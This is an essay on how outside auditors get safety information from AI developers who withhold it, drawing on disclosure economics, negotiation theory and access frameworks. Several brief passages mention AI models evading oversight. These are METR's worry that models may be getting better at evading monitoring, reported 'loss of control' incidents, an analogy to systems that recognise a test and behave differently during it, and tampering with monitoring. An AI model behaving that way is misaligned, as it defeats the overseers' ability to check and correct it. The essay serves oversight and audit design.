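# Getting safety information from AI developers that refuse to disclose it

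## What auditors ask for and what developers withhold

An AI safety audit is an outside check on whether an advanced AI model is as safe as its developer claims, and whether the developer handles the model's risks as it promised. Developers are the companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. An auditor, also called an evaluator or assessor, is any outside person or organization that does the checking. Auditors work from safety information, which is any evidence that bears on a model's risks, including test results, training records, incident logs, descriptions of safeguards, records of internal decisions, and access to the model itself. Because nearly all of this is stored on the developer's servers or known only to its staff, auditors have to ask the developer for it, and the developer can refuse.

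How to respond to a refusal depends on what the developer is protecting. A developer that withholds its training method may be guarding something a rival would copy, in which case the two sides can look for terms that give the auditor enough information without revealing any of it to rivals. But a developer may also withhold a test result because it is bad. A confidentiality agreement seldom helps then, because the public wants the audit in order to learn about such results. A developer hiding a bad result can also cite trade secrets as easily as a developer with real trade secrets to protect.

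### Who audits, and why they need permission

The outsiders with the most access to AI developers are mostly small nonprofits. METR, which studies whether AI systems could do serious harm by acting on their own, is funded by donations. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models and credits for using them. Apollo Research mainly tests models for deception, SecureBio tests whether they could help people make biological weapons, and Transluce specialises in methods that look inside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced models.

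Governments run their own testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Both have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) links such bodies and has ten members, including Kenya and the European Union.

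Commercial firms are newer to auditing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which already had a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. Accenture's staff at Anthropic are embedded auditors, who work inside a developer's premises and systems for weeks or months. University researchers and journalists also audit developers, usually using only public material.

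Permission matters because most leading developers keep their models' weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, on their own machines. Customers send text in and get text back through an API, an interface through which one program calls another. Anyone can test a released model this way, up to a point, but probing its safeguards may break the terms of use. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith. Before release, outsiders can test nothing unless the developer lets them. Some developers publish their weights for download, which lets auditors study the model without asking, but the company's internal records remain private.

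According to NPR, no law required developers to undergo third-party evaluation as of September 2026. Some places do impose legal duties to disclose, and public authorities can have stronger rights than private auditors. Draft EU rules, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) describes them, would let the European Commission inspect model weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever the developer's own employees can access. A nonprofit has no such powers. If its talks with a developer fail, the developer can still release the model, and the nonprofit can examine only the public product. The developer therefore has the better BATNA, the negotiation term for a party's best option if talks fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model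 Forum (2025), accepts that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add expertise, with the qualifier "where appropriate".

### Three kinds of access

What an auditor can find out depends on the kind of access it has. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between kinds of access, and Brundage and colleagues were still using its distinctions two years later.

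Black-box access lets an auditor query a model and see its outputs, and nothing more. The auditor can show that a model is capable of a harmful act, such as explaining how to break into a hospital's network, by finding a single prompt that produces it, but cannot establish that the model will never do it. If an auditor sends 3,000 requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be one in a thousand, since a model with that rate would pass all 3,000 about 5% of the time (0.999^3000). At that rate, a service handling a million such requests a day would fail about a thousand times daily. This calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, and people who want to misuse a model do not write typical requests.

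White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes on its way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and also train the model further. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters its users by pandering to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers that self-declared conservatives and liberals receive, and these examples may not be representative. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the activations. If the classifier fails, the activations probably do not contain that information, in which case the model cannot be acting on it. This is stronger evidence but not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Further training can show whether the model still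 has an ability that the developer trained it to suppress. The developer can allow all of this without handing over a copy of the model, by running the auditor's computations on its own servers or having the auditor work on site.

Studying a model's weights cannot show whether the developer's staff saw a failure in testing and released the model anyway. For that, an auditor needs documents and records about development, including methods, source code, training data, internal test results and deployment details. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues would also like auditors to have logs of computing use, board minutes, escalation threads, staff interviews and casual conversations with employees. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an audit based on this kind of access, a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe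 by automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included internal monitoring for signs that its research was accelerating and an internal survey of how the models were used. Querying the model could not have replaced either. However, records cannot show how a model will respond to an attack that nobody at the company thought of trying.

Auditors seldom get all three. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, most evaluators had only the same access as the public, and developers rarely if ever shared training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training. Where published sources were lacking, they relied on their own experience, and many of them work for auditing bodies, which stand to gain from wider access. Access has since deepened in some cases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI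 each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In June METR (2026) had similar access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, plus a version with fewer safeguards and written answers to a questionnaire. METR still concluded that no ordinary test before release could show whether successive models were becoming better behaved or only better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. Finding out would take deep access to internal systems.

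### How developers refuse

A developer can withhold information by not replying. NPR asked Anthropic for comment on a story that raised Accenture's possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic did not respond. Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address it. Silence is awkward for an auditor because the developer has given no reason that the auditor can examine or answer.

A developer can also deny access outright, and the public often cannot tell when this happens. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release, but that may be because developers refused or because nobody asked.

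Perhaps more often, developers give auditors access but keep its scope narrow. Brundage and colleagues found that the pilots METR and Apollo had carried out by the start of 2026 involved API-level testing, a limited set of documents, some private assurances from the companies and a single staff interview. Under its November 2026 agreement with Apollo, OpenAI chooses which employees the auditors may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

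Late delivery is easier to measure. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing a model called Astra before release. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, then got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice is common. According to AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several auditors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. A published norm like this can serve as an objective standard, a measure of fair terms that neither party controls, though a developer might object that auditors wrote this one and that SecureBio helped found the forum behind it.

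Developers can ask auditors to redact material from their reports, and only someone who has read the full text can tell whether a redaction is harmless or serious. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 covered some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that they changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. In the four-company pilot, participants could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admitted that, to protect working relationships, it left out certain unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. A record of redactions would not show omissions of this kind.

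A developer may also keep a veto over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared, and METR had accepted the same condition for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR described an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and leave the conclusions about risk alone, and said it had changed no conclusion in response. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. The four-company pilot dropped this right of approval over the public report, but instead let each company withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

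Finally, the developer may never have run the test. An auditor who asks for the result then gets nothing, though the developer hasn't lied. Brundage and colleagues complain that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. Vague claims also leave auditors with no definite result to request. Unless a developer lists the tests it has run, outsiders can rarely tell whether it is hiding a test or never ran it.

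Auditors can make some of this visible by publishing a statement of limits that describes what they requested, what the developer refused or redacted, and how that affected the conclusions. METR opened its pilot report with a short one, saying that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted.

### The reasons developers give

In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) introduced the company's most capable model at the time but gave no details of its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not say which reason applied to which item, so readers cannot tell whether it withheld the model's size for safety or for competitive reasons. OpenAI did provide a long system card, a document on the model's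 risks and safety testing, and committed to independent auditing. It also promised further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. In principle, this left room for selected auditors to receive details that OpenAI refused to give the public.

When a developer says "we will not describe the training method", negotiation theorists would call that a position, which is what a party says it demands or refuses. The party's reason for its position is an interest. The reason a developer states may be an incomplete account of its interest.

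Later refusals have had a wider range of reasons. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Developers also withhold details of how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons, because the details themselves could help an attacker. Legal risk is another reason. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general spoke of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Incident records are among the first things a safety auditor asks to see. Sometimes government rules restrict disclosure regardless of what the developer wants. Chinese law, for instance, requires security assessments before personal or "important" data can leave the country, which may keep foreign auditors out.

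How far an outsider can check a reason varies a good deal.

| Stated reason | The claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A rival would copy the material | Whether the developer or a rival has already published the same kind of detail |
| Security | Attackers would exploit the material, or the weights might leak | Very little, unless a trusted expert reads the full version |
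| Customer privacy | The records contain users' conversations | Whether the request covers personal data at all, and what privacy law and the developer's own terms allow |
| Legal exposure | A court or regulator could use the material against the company | Whether lawsuits or investigations are public; the lawyers' advice stays private |
| Cost or infeasibility | The work would take too much time or computing, or is impossible | Whether another developer has done it, and roughly what the computing would cost |
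| A government's request | An agency wants the material kept secret | Whether the agency will confirm it |

When a developer withholds information to protect security or trade secrets, the most direct check is to let one auditor read everything and report on what was removed. Brundage and colleagues report that METR has done this for Anthropic, reading an unredacted safety document so that it could say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. The check covers only what the parties agree to show the auditor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the follow-up to its May 2026 review, states that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

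## Disclosure theory: when silence is costly and when it pays

An auditor who gets no answer can still draw a conclusion from the silence. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly as it arises in shops and stock markets. A seller knows something about its product that buyers do not, and it may keep quiet but may not lie, so buyers must decide what its silence means. In the simplest version of the theory, a seller never gains by keeping quiet, and every seller discloses everything. AI developers don't disclose everything, so the theory is most useful for working out which of its assumptions fail, and whether an auditor can do anything about it.

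### Unravelling

Suppose every developer's model has a safety score, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. The public, meaning customers, investors and officials, cannot see the scores, so it assumes a silent developer has the average score of all the silent ones.

If nobody discloses, the public credits everyone with 50, and every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. Once they do, the silent developers are those between 0 and 50, who average 25, so those between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and on towards 0. It cannot settle above 0, because if everyone below some score T stays silent, the public credits them with T/2, and those between T/2 and T gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling.

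Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A label promising "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the "worst possible quality consistent with his disclosure". By the same logic, if a developer reports only that its model scored below some danger threshold, readers should assume that it scored just below. Although this reasoning can be explained as a series of rounds, Grossman's buyers complete it at once, without any past experience of the seller. The argument works even when there is only one seller.

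Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. He noted that the result requires buyers to be able to check both the facts they hear and the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second version of his model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Likewise, a developer that has run 200 tests but has room to describe only 20 would pick its best 20. An auditor can improve on this by choosing the 20 itself. But it should be careful about drawing conclusions about the other 180, because Milgrom assumed that all the data were of one comparable kind, and a good result on a bioweapons test is weak evidence about whether a model deceives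 its users.

### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of disclosure, such as the harm done when a rival learns something useful. Smith derives the result for the general case in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes. It is easy to work out for scores spread evenly from 0 to 100.

Let the cost be c, measured in the same points as the score. A developer with score x ends up with x − c if it discloses. If everyone below a cut-off T is silent, a silent developer gets T/2. The developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two:

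T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With c = 15, the cut-off is 30, and the public credits silent developers with 15. A developer that scores 40 discloses because it nets 25 rather than 15, while one that scores 20 stays silent because disclosing would net it only 5. When c is 50 or more, no developer gains by disclosing, since even a perfect score nets no more than the 50 that every developer gets when all are silent. The table shows the process round by round.

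| Round | Free disclosure: who is silent | Credit for silence | Cost of 15: who is silent | Credit for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | everyone | 50 | everyone | 50 |
| 1 | below 50 | 25 | below 65 | 32.5 |
| 2 | below 25 | 12.5 | below 47.5 | 23.8 |
| 3 | below 12.5 | 6.3 | below 38.8 | 19.4 |
| Limit | nobody above 0 | 0 | below 30 | 15 |

Developers that score below 30 all stay silent, so outsiders can't tell them apart, but their reasons differ. Suppose an auditor privately offers one of them a way to disclose its score without revealing any secrets, while the public still assumes that a silent developer scores 15. A developer that scores between 15 and 30 would accept, because it was silent only to protect its secrets. A developer that scores below 15 would still refuse, because disclosing its score would lower the public's estimate of it.

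If the auditor instead publicly offers the free method to every developer, none can still blame its silence on the burden of disclosing. Observers then give silent developers less benefit of the doubt, and the whole group unravels as its members choose to disclose. An auditor with a good confidentiality arrangement therefore has a reason to advertise it, because doing so puts pressure even on developers that never take it up.

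Auditors can lower c by reading documents on the developer's premises, or by reporting a conclusion without the method behind it. They can also wait for c to fall. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a slide presentation on the model, that the commercial cost of disclosure may shrink over time, and that the cut-off falls with it. A training method that rivals would copy today may be common knowledge in a year. Waiting has a drawback for a safety audit, because the public will be using the model in the meantime.

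Costly disclosure also leaves developers worse off as a group. In the example, seven in ten disclose and lose 15 points each, so developers average 39.5 points instead of the 50 they would average if all stayed silent. Smith observes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit never to disclose. This may be part of the appeal of a blanket policy against discussing a subject, which a company can adopt before it knows whether a result is good or bad. But unless the policy is binding, the developer with the best result has a reason to break it.

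### When the result itself is costly

These examples all fit a general rule that a developer discloses only if disclosure would hurt it less than silence. Disclosure can lower the public's opinion of the developer once people see the result, expose its secrets, cause legal trouble and take up staff time. Silence raises suspicion and may also bring a penalty for withholding.

Verrecchia's c is the same for every developer, which is reasonable for trade secrets, but legal exposure grows as the result gets worse. Suppose disclosure has no other downside, but publishing a score below 30 brings a lawsuit that takes away 20 points. A developer that scores 29 would be left with 9 if it disclosed and 15 if it joined the silent developers below 30. Every developer below 30 therefore stays silent, and a confidentiality agreement would not make their results public.

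A penalty for silence can change the outcome if it is large enough. Call the penalty f. For penalties between 5 and 20 points, the developer at the cut-off is indifferent when

T − 20 = T/2 − f, so T = 40 − 2f.

A penalty of 10 for silence lowers the cut-off from 30 to 20. Full disclosure requires a penalty of 20, equal to the cost of the lawsuit. If the law penalizes developers more for disclosing a bad finding than for staying silent, those with bad findings have a reason to stay silent. An auditor cannot fine anyone, but a regulator can, and a large customer can refuse to buy from a developer that withholds its results.

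In principle, therefore, even bad results can be obtained. In the simplest version of the theory, even the worst developer gains nothing from silence, because the public already assumes the worst about any developer that stays silent.

### When the developer may have nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price if released but leave the firm's future earnings unchanged. A rival gains nothing from such information, so Verrecchia's cost does not explain why managers withhold it. As Smith sets out, Dye's explanation is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has the information.

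Take 200 developers. Half of them have no evidence about their models' safety, and their true scores average 50. The other 100 know their scores, which run evenly from 0 to 100, so about T of them score below any given T. If these T developers keep quiet, there are 100 + T silent developers in all. Their scores add up to 100 × 50 for the uninformed plus T × T/2 for those who are hiding something. Disclosure is free, so the developer at the cut-off is indifferent when the average of the silent group equals its own score:

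(5,000 + T²/2) / (100 + T) = T

T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0

T = −100 + √20,000 ≈ 41.4

Informed developers that score below about 41 stay silent, and the public credits them with 41. A developer that knows its model deserves a 5 therefore gains a lot by staying silent. Even a little doubt about whether developers have evidence does a lot to protect those with low scores. If only one developer in ten lacked evidence, the cut-off would still be 24, and at one in a hundred it would be 9.

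Auditors should also avoid claiming that silence proves a bad result. Of the 141 silent developers, 100 have no result to hide, so the claim would be wrong for about seven in ten of them.

It is better to ask first whether the developer ran the test, and then ask for the result. If the developer says yes, its silence about the result looks much worse, because it can no longer be mistaken for a developer that has no result. Smith notes that Dye's uninformed managers have no credible way of showing that they are uninformed. The question therefore works best when the auditor can check the answer, for instance through computing logs or staff interviews, or when a false answer carries a penalty. Even an unchecked answer has some value, because a developer that ran the test would have to lie to deny it, rather than just keep quiet about the result, and the lie may come out later in court. A developer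 may refuse to answer this question too, either because it is hiding a result or because it is embarrassed at never having looked, and both reflect badly on it.

Outside evidence can also prompt disclosure. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) considered what happens when investors learn bad news on their own. Managers who had kept quiet may then come forward to show that matters are less bad than investors fear, which reveals that they had the information all along. In the example, suppose researchers testing a public product establish that its score cannot be above 30. The scale now runs from 0 to 30, and the cut-off falls in proportion, from 41 to about 12. A developer that scores 25 was below the old cut-off but is above the new one, so it now has a reason to publish. Even an auditor with only black-box access can produce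 such evidence.

### Choosing not to test

So far we have assumed that luck determines whether the developer has evidence. In practice, the developer decides whether to gather it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found what they call a paradox: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

In the simplest case, testing is free and everyone knows it. If disclosure is voluntary, the public has no reason to believe a developer that claims not to have tested. It assumes that the developer tested and disliked the result, so the developer may as well test and publish. Now suppose the law requires developers to publish any result they have. A law-abiding developer with a result would have published it, so the public infers from silence that the developer didn't test, and credits it with the average score of 50. Testing would also give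 the developer 50 on average, but if a score below 30 brings the 20-point lawsuit, it has a three in ten chance of losing 20 points. Testing then has an expected outcome of 44, so the developer does better not to test.

A duty to publish results can therefore leave the public with less information than before, unless a duty to test comes with it. Auditors without legal powers can get some of the effect of a duty to test by naming the tests they expect, or by running the tests themselves. It also helps to ask for a commitment to publish before the test, when neither side knows the result and a developer may agree to publish whatever comes out. Once the result is known, only a developer with a good one is likely to agree. The developer in the example expects to lose 6 points by signing early, so it would still need some compensation, which it would have to negotiate with the auditor.

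Testing advanced models costs money, which gives developers another excuse for silence. In Steven Shavell's 1994 model, testing costs vary among sellers and buyers cannot see them, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller found the test too expensive or disliked the result. An auditor can weaken this excuse by publishing an estimate of what the test costs or by offering to pay for it.

A developer that does test can still choose a test that reveals little. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) concludes that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. Someone acting for the public could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. This suggests asking AI developers for the score and the test conditions as well as the pass/fail result. If a developer will give only the pass/fail result, the auditor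 can at least press for a harder test.

### Claims that nobody can check

Unravelling depends on buyers being able to verify what sellers disclose. Grossman's diamond seller can state a weight, which anyone with a scale can confirm. A patient can't verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, partly because "best" has no definite meaning. If bad sellers can make the same claim just as easily as good ones, buyers can't use it to tell them apart, and good sellers lose their reason to speak up.

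Outsiders can't easily verify a developer's claim that "our safeguards are robust." An auditor can help replace it with a claim that is easier to check, such as that a named outside team spent 200 hours trying to extract instructions for a specified weapon and failed. A developer with strong safeguards should welcome the more exact wording, because a rival with weak safeguards could not truthfully use it.

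Grossman substitutes a warranty for disclosure when quality is too hard to describe or inspect. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built, but can easily see that it has broken down. A full warranty pays the buyer the difference in value between a working product and a broken one, so the buyer no longer needs to know the quality. Buyers grow suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty.

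Warranties cover only part of AI safety. No developer could pay for a catastrophe, most of the victims would not be its customers, and it could be hard to prove which model caused the harm. A developer could still promise a fixed payment to anyone who demonstrates a particular failure, provided that a third party judges the demonstration. Refusing to offer even a modest payment would suggest that the developer doubts its own safeguard, but the evidence would be weak because lawyers dislike open-ended promises for other reasons.

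### Audiences that do not punish silence

Grossman's buyers always draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose that only half the public does, and that the other half ignores the silence and still credits the developer with 50. The average credit for silence is then half of 50 plus half of T/2. Setting this equal to T gives a cut-off of 33, so developers below it stay silent even though disclosure is free and every developer is known to have its results. If the whole public ignores silence, every developer below 50 stays silent. A later section covers experiments on how people actually treat silence.

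People may also understand the silence and not care. If customers choose a model mainly for its abilities and price, a point of safety reputation is worth little to the developer, so even a small disclosure cost outweighs it. In the cost model, halving the value of each point has the same effect as doubling c, so the cut-off rises from 30 to 60.

An auditor can counter inattention by publishing a statement of limits, but that helps much less against indifference. To counter indifference, the auditor needs an audience, such as an insurer, a government buyer or a regulator, that has a stake in the answer and can withhold something from the developer.

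### How well the models fit AI developers

These models come from commerce and finance, and the worked numbers use an invented scale, so the 30 and the 41 are not estimates for a real company. The direction of each effect is more reliable because it does not depend on the scores being evenly spread. A higher disclosure cost or more doubt about who has evidence generally means more silence.

Smith argues that disclosure costs are the more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information. His examples are companies that redact contracts in their filings with the US securities regulator, and managers who decline to give amounts, places or dates on calls with investors. He says Dye's model may fit better when outsiders cannot tell whether the information exists, as with clinical trials whose results arrive at unknown times. OpenAI obviously knew the size of GPT-4 when it declined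 to publish it, so ignorance cannot have been the reason. But outsiders usually cannot be sure that a developer has the result of a particular safety test.

Grossman and Milgrom's assumption of a single scale, on which everyone agrees which results are good, fits less well. A test showing that a model can break into computer networks is bad news for a safety official but a selling point for some customers. Silence about such a test is hard to interpret, since the developer may be hiding a danger or an advantage. Smith points out that firms also tend to withhold good news when it would help their competitors. A developer that finds a cheap and effective safeguard might keep it secret so that rivals cannot copy it, and an auditor who took its silence as a sign of bad results would be wrong.

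The models also assume that managers care only about how outsiders value the firm now. Real managers disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, according to statistical estimates that Smith cites. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear a lawsuit for disclosing too late. Both motives could apply to AI developers, and may help explain why OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4. Concern for the future can also discourage disclosure, because a developer that publishes a result for one model will have to explain itself if it publishes nothing for the next. The first disclosure may therefore hurt the developer more than its contents alone would.

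Finally, most of these models treat each firm separately, but the leading AI developers watch one another closely. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) describes how other banks made similar announcements after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries. One firm's disclosure shows that the information exists and that a company can survive publishing it, which makes its rivals' excuses less believable. An auditor facing several refusals may therefore do best to start with the developer that probably has the best result, even if the auditor is more worried about the others.

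## Bargaining theory: interests, standards and the limits of agreement

In the disclosure models, the developer alone decides whether to disclose information. An auditor can also bargain with the developer over terms that make disclosure less burdensome. Negotiation theory covers how two sides find such terms, as well as disputes where none exist.

The best-known book on bargaining theory is *Getting to Yes* (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury. It has sold millions of copies, according to *Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the Harvard Law Review. Fisher and Ury thought people negotiate badly when they state a demand, defend it and give ground only under pressure. They advised negotiators to find out what interests lie behind the other side's demands, devise terms that serve those interests, and settle any remaining disagreement by a standard that neither side controls.

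### What a refusal protects

One of Fisher and Ury's examples is the 1978 talks between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had held since the 1967 war. Egypt demanded all of it back and Israel insisted on keeping part, so no line on the map could satisfy both. But Egypt mainly wanted sovereignty, while Israel wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. Egypt got the whole peninsula back and agreed to keep large parts of it demilitarised.

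Suppose an auditor asks for a copy of a model's training data and the developer refuses. It is more useful to ask what the developer is protecting than to settle for half of the data, which could still leak and would support only a weak conclusion. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists several possible reasons for refusing. The data may have been expensive to collect, especially if people were paid to rate the model's answers. It may contain users' private messages, which data protection law restricts. Secrecy may also help the developer defend itself against copyright claims.

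The auditor should also say why it wants the data. If it only wants to know whether its test questions leaked into the training data, which would inflate the model's scores, it can ask the developer to search for them and report the number of matches. That protects the developer's investment and its users' privacy. Even a developer worried about copyright might agree, since the number wouldn't reveal whose books the developer copied. If the auditor wants to know whose books were copied, however, the answer is what the developer wants to hide, so no method of searching will help.

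Auditors also take positions, and developers can ask about the reasons behind them. An auditor may demand to see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. A developer may refuse because attackers can use these numbers to work out details of the model's design. Bucknall and his co-authors explain that auditors want the probabilities partly because having them means fewer repetitions of a test are needed to get a reliable average. If that is the auditor's reason, the developer could withhold the probabilities and pay for the extra runs. This would not help an auditor who needs them for another reason, such as calculating how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

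A company also has more than one interest. Its security staff may worry about a leak, its lawyers about a lawsuit, and its researchers about spending a month answering questions, but the auditor hears a single refusal from whoever handles outside requests. An auditor who can talk to the security staff directly may find that they object to only one file out of fifty.

### Terms that protect both sides' secrets

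Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as an overlap between what one party wants to keep private and what the other requires for the audit. If each party needs something the other wants to keep private, they have a mutual privacy problem. The developer can immediately hand over anything the auditor requires that lies outside the overlap, and the talks can concentrate on the rest.

When the overlap consists of trade secrets, the usual answer is on-site review with limited redaction. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the auditors, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for the auditors. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases a regulator would get the full one. Giving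 the full report to a regulator protects better against excessive redaction than giving it to the board, which may share the company's reasons for keeping a bad finding quiet.

A developer that trusts an auditor may still worry that the auditor's staff will later work for a competitor. Auditors also work with competing developers, and can unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditing bodies, in either direction. They also point to company mergers, where "clean teams" read a rival's confidential files but take no part in decisions that the files could influence. However, the field has only a few hundred specialists, and those in a cooling-off period cannot audit.

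Security worries vary with the kind of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, sort them into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what the auditor sees
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways around its safeguards
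- accidental exposure
- stolen passwords or other credentials
- access that continues after the audit has ended

Hurel and colleagues then match these risks to types of access, so that the two sides can discuss a particular danger instead of security in general. For example, an auditor who can only read a model's weights cannot tamper with them, so a developer that fears tampering can grant read-only access. Requests can also be divided by depth, since "training data" might mean a description of the dataset, a sample, or the whole thing. They recommend giving auditors only the access they need, for a limited time, under technical, procedural and contractual controls that a named party maintains. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff of leading developers, and Google supported the project. This involvement will make the recommendations harder for developers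 to dismiss, though auditors may wonder whether developers' fears got more attention than their own needs.

Other industries already use controlled rooms and monitored laptops, but privacy technology is less mature. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that can run a calculation without showing the contents to the machine's owner. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software from the nonprofit OpenMined that uses enclaves to keep both sides' material private. As of January 2026, the two organizations had used it only on small systems not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues. An earlier demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the auditor.

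A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about a model, such as its score on a certain test, without revealing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed versions designed for auditing, all of which assumed that the developer could see the whole test. They knew of no way for a developer to prove that it was not recording an auditor's questions.

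Auditors want to keep their tests from developers because a developer that trains on the questions will get good scores whether or not its model has improved. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering wheel position, and reduced their emissions during it. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system being tested, so it would not need such clues.

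Yet developers have a reason to watch auditors at work, to make sure they stay within the agreed limits. A neutral intermediary could watch instead and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Keeping the auditor's methods secret can also make an audit worse. After an early audit by the group now known as METR, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give the auditor more access and information and leave its methods alone. The auditor might lose some time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but the audit would stay independent.

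### Standards that neither side controls

Even when both sides understand each other's reasons, they may disagree about how much access is enough. Fisher and Ury recommend looking for an objective standard, such as a law, a precedent, the market price or professional practice. With a standard, the developer can justify an agreement to its board and concede a point without seeming to yield to pressure. The standard also limits what the auditor can ask for.

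The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 could serve as such a standard. They describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor works from | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, a few internal documents and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and practice |
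| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of the model's internals, samples of training logs, incident records and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | A full view of every model, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
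| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

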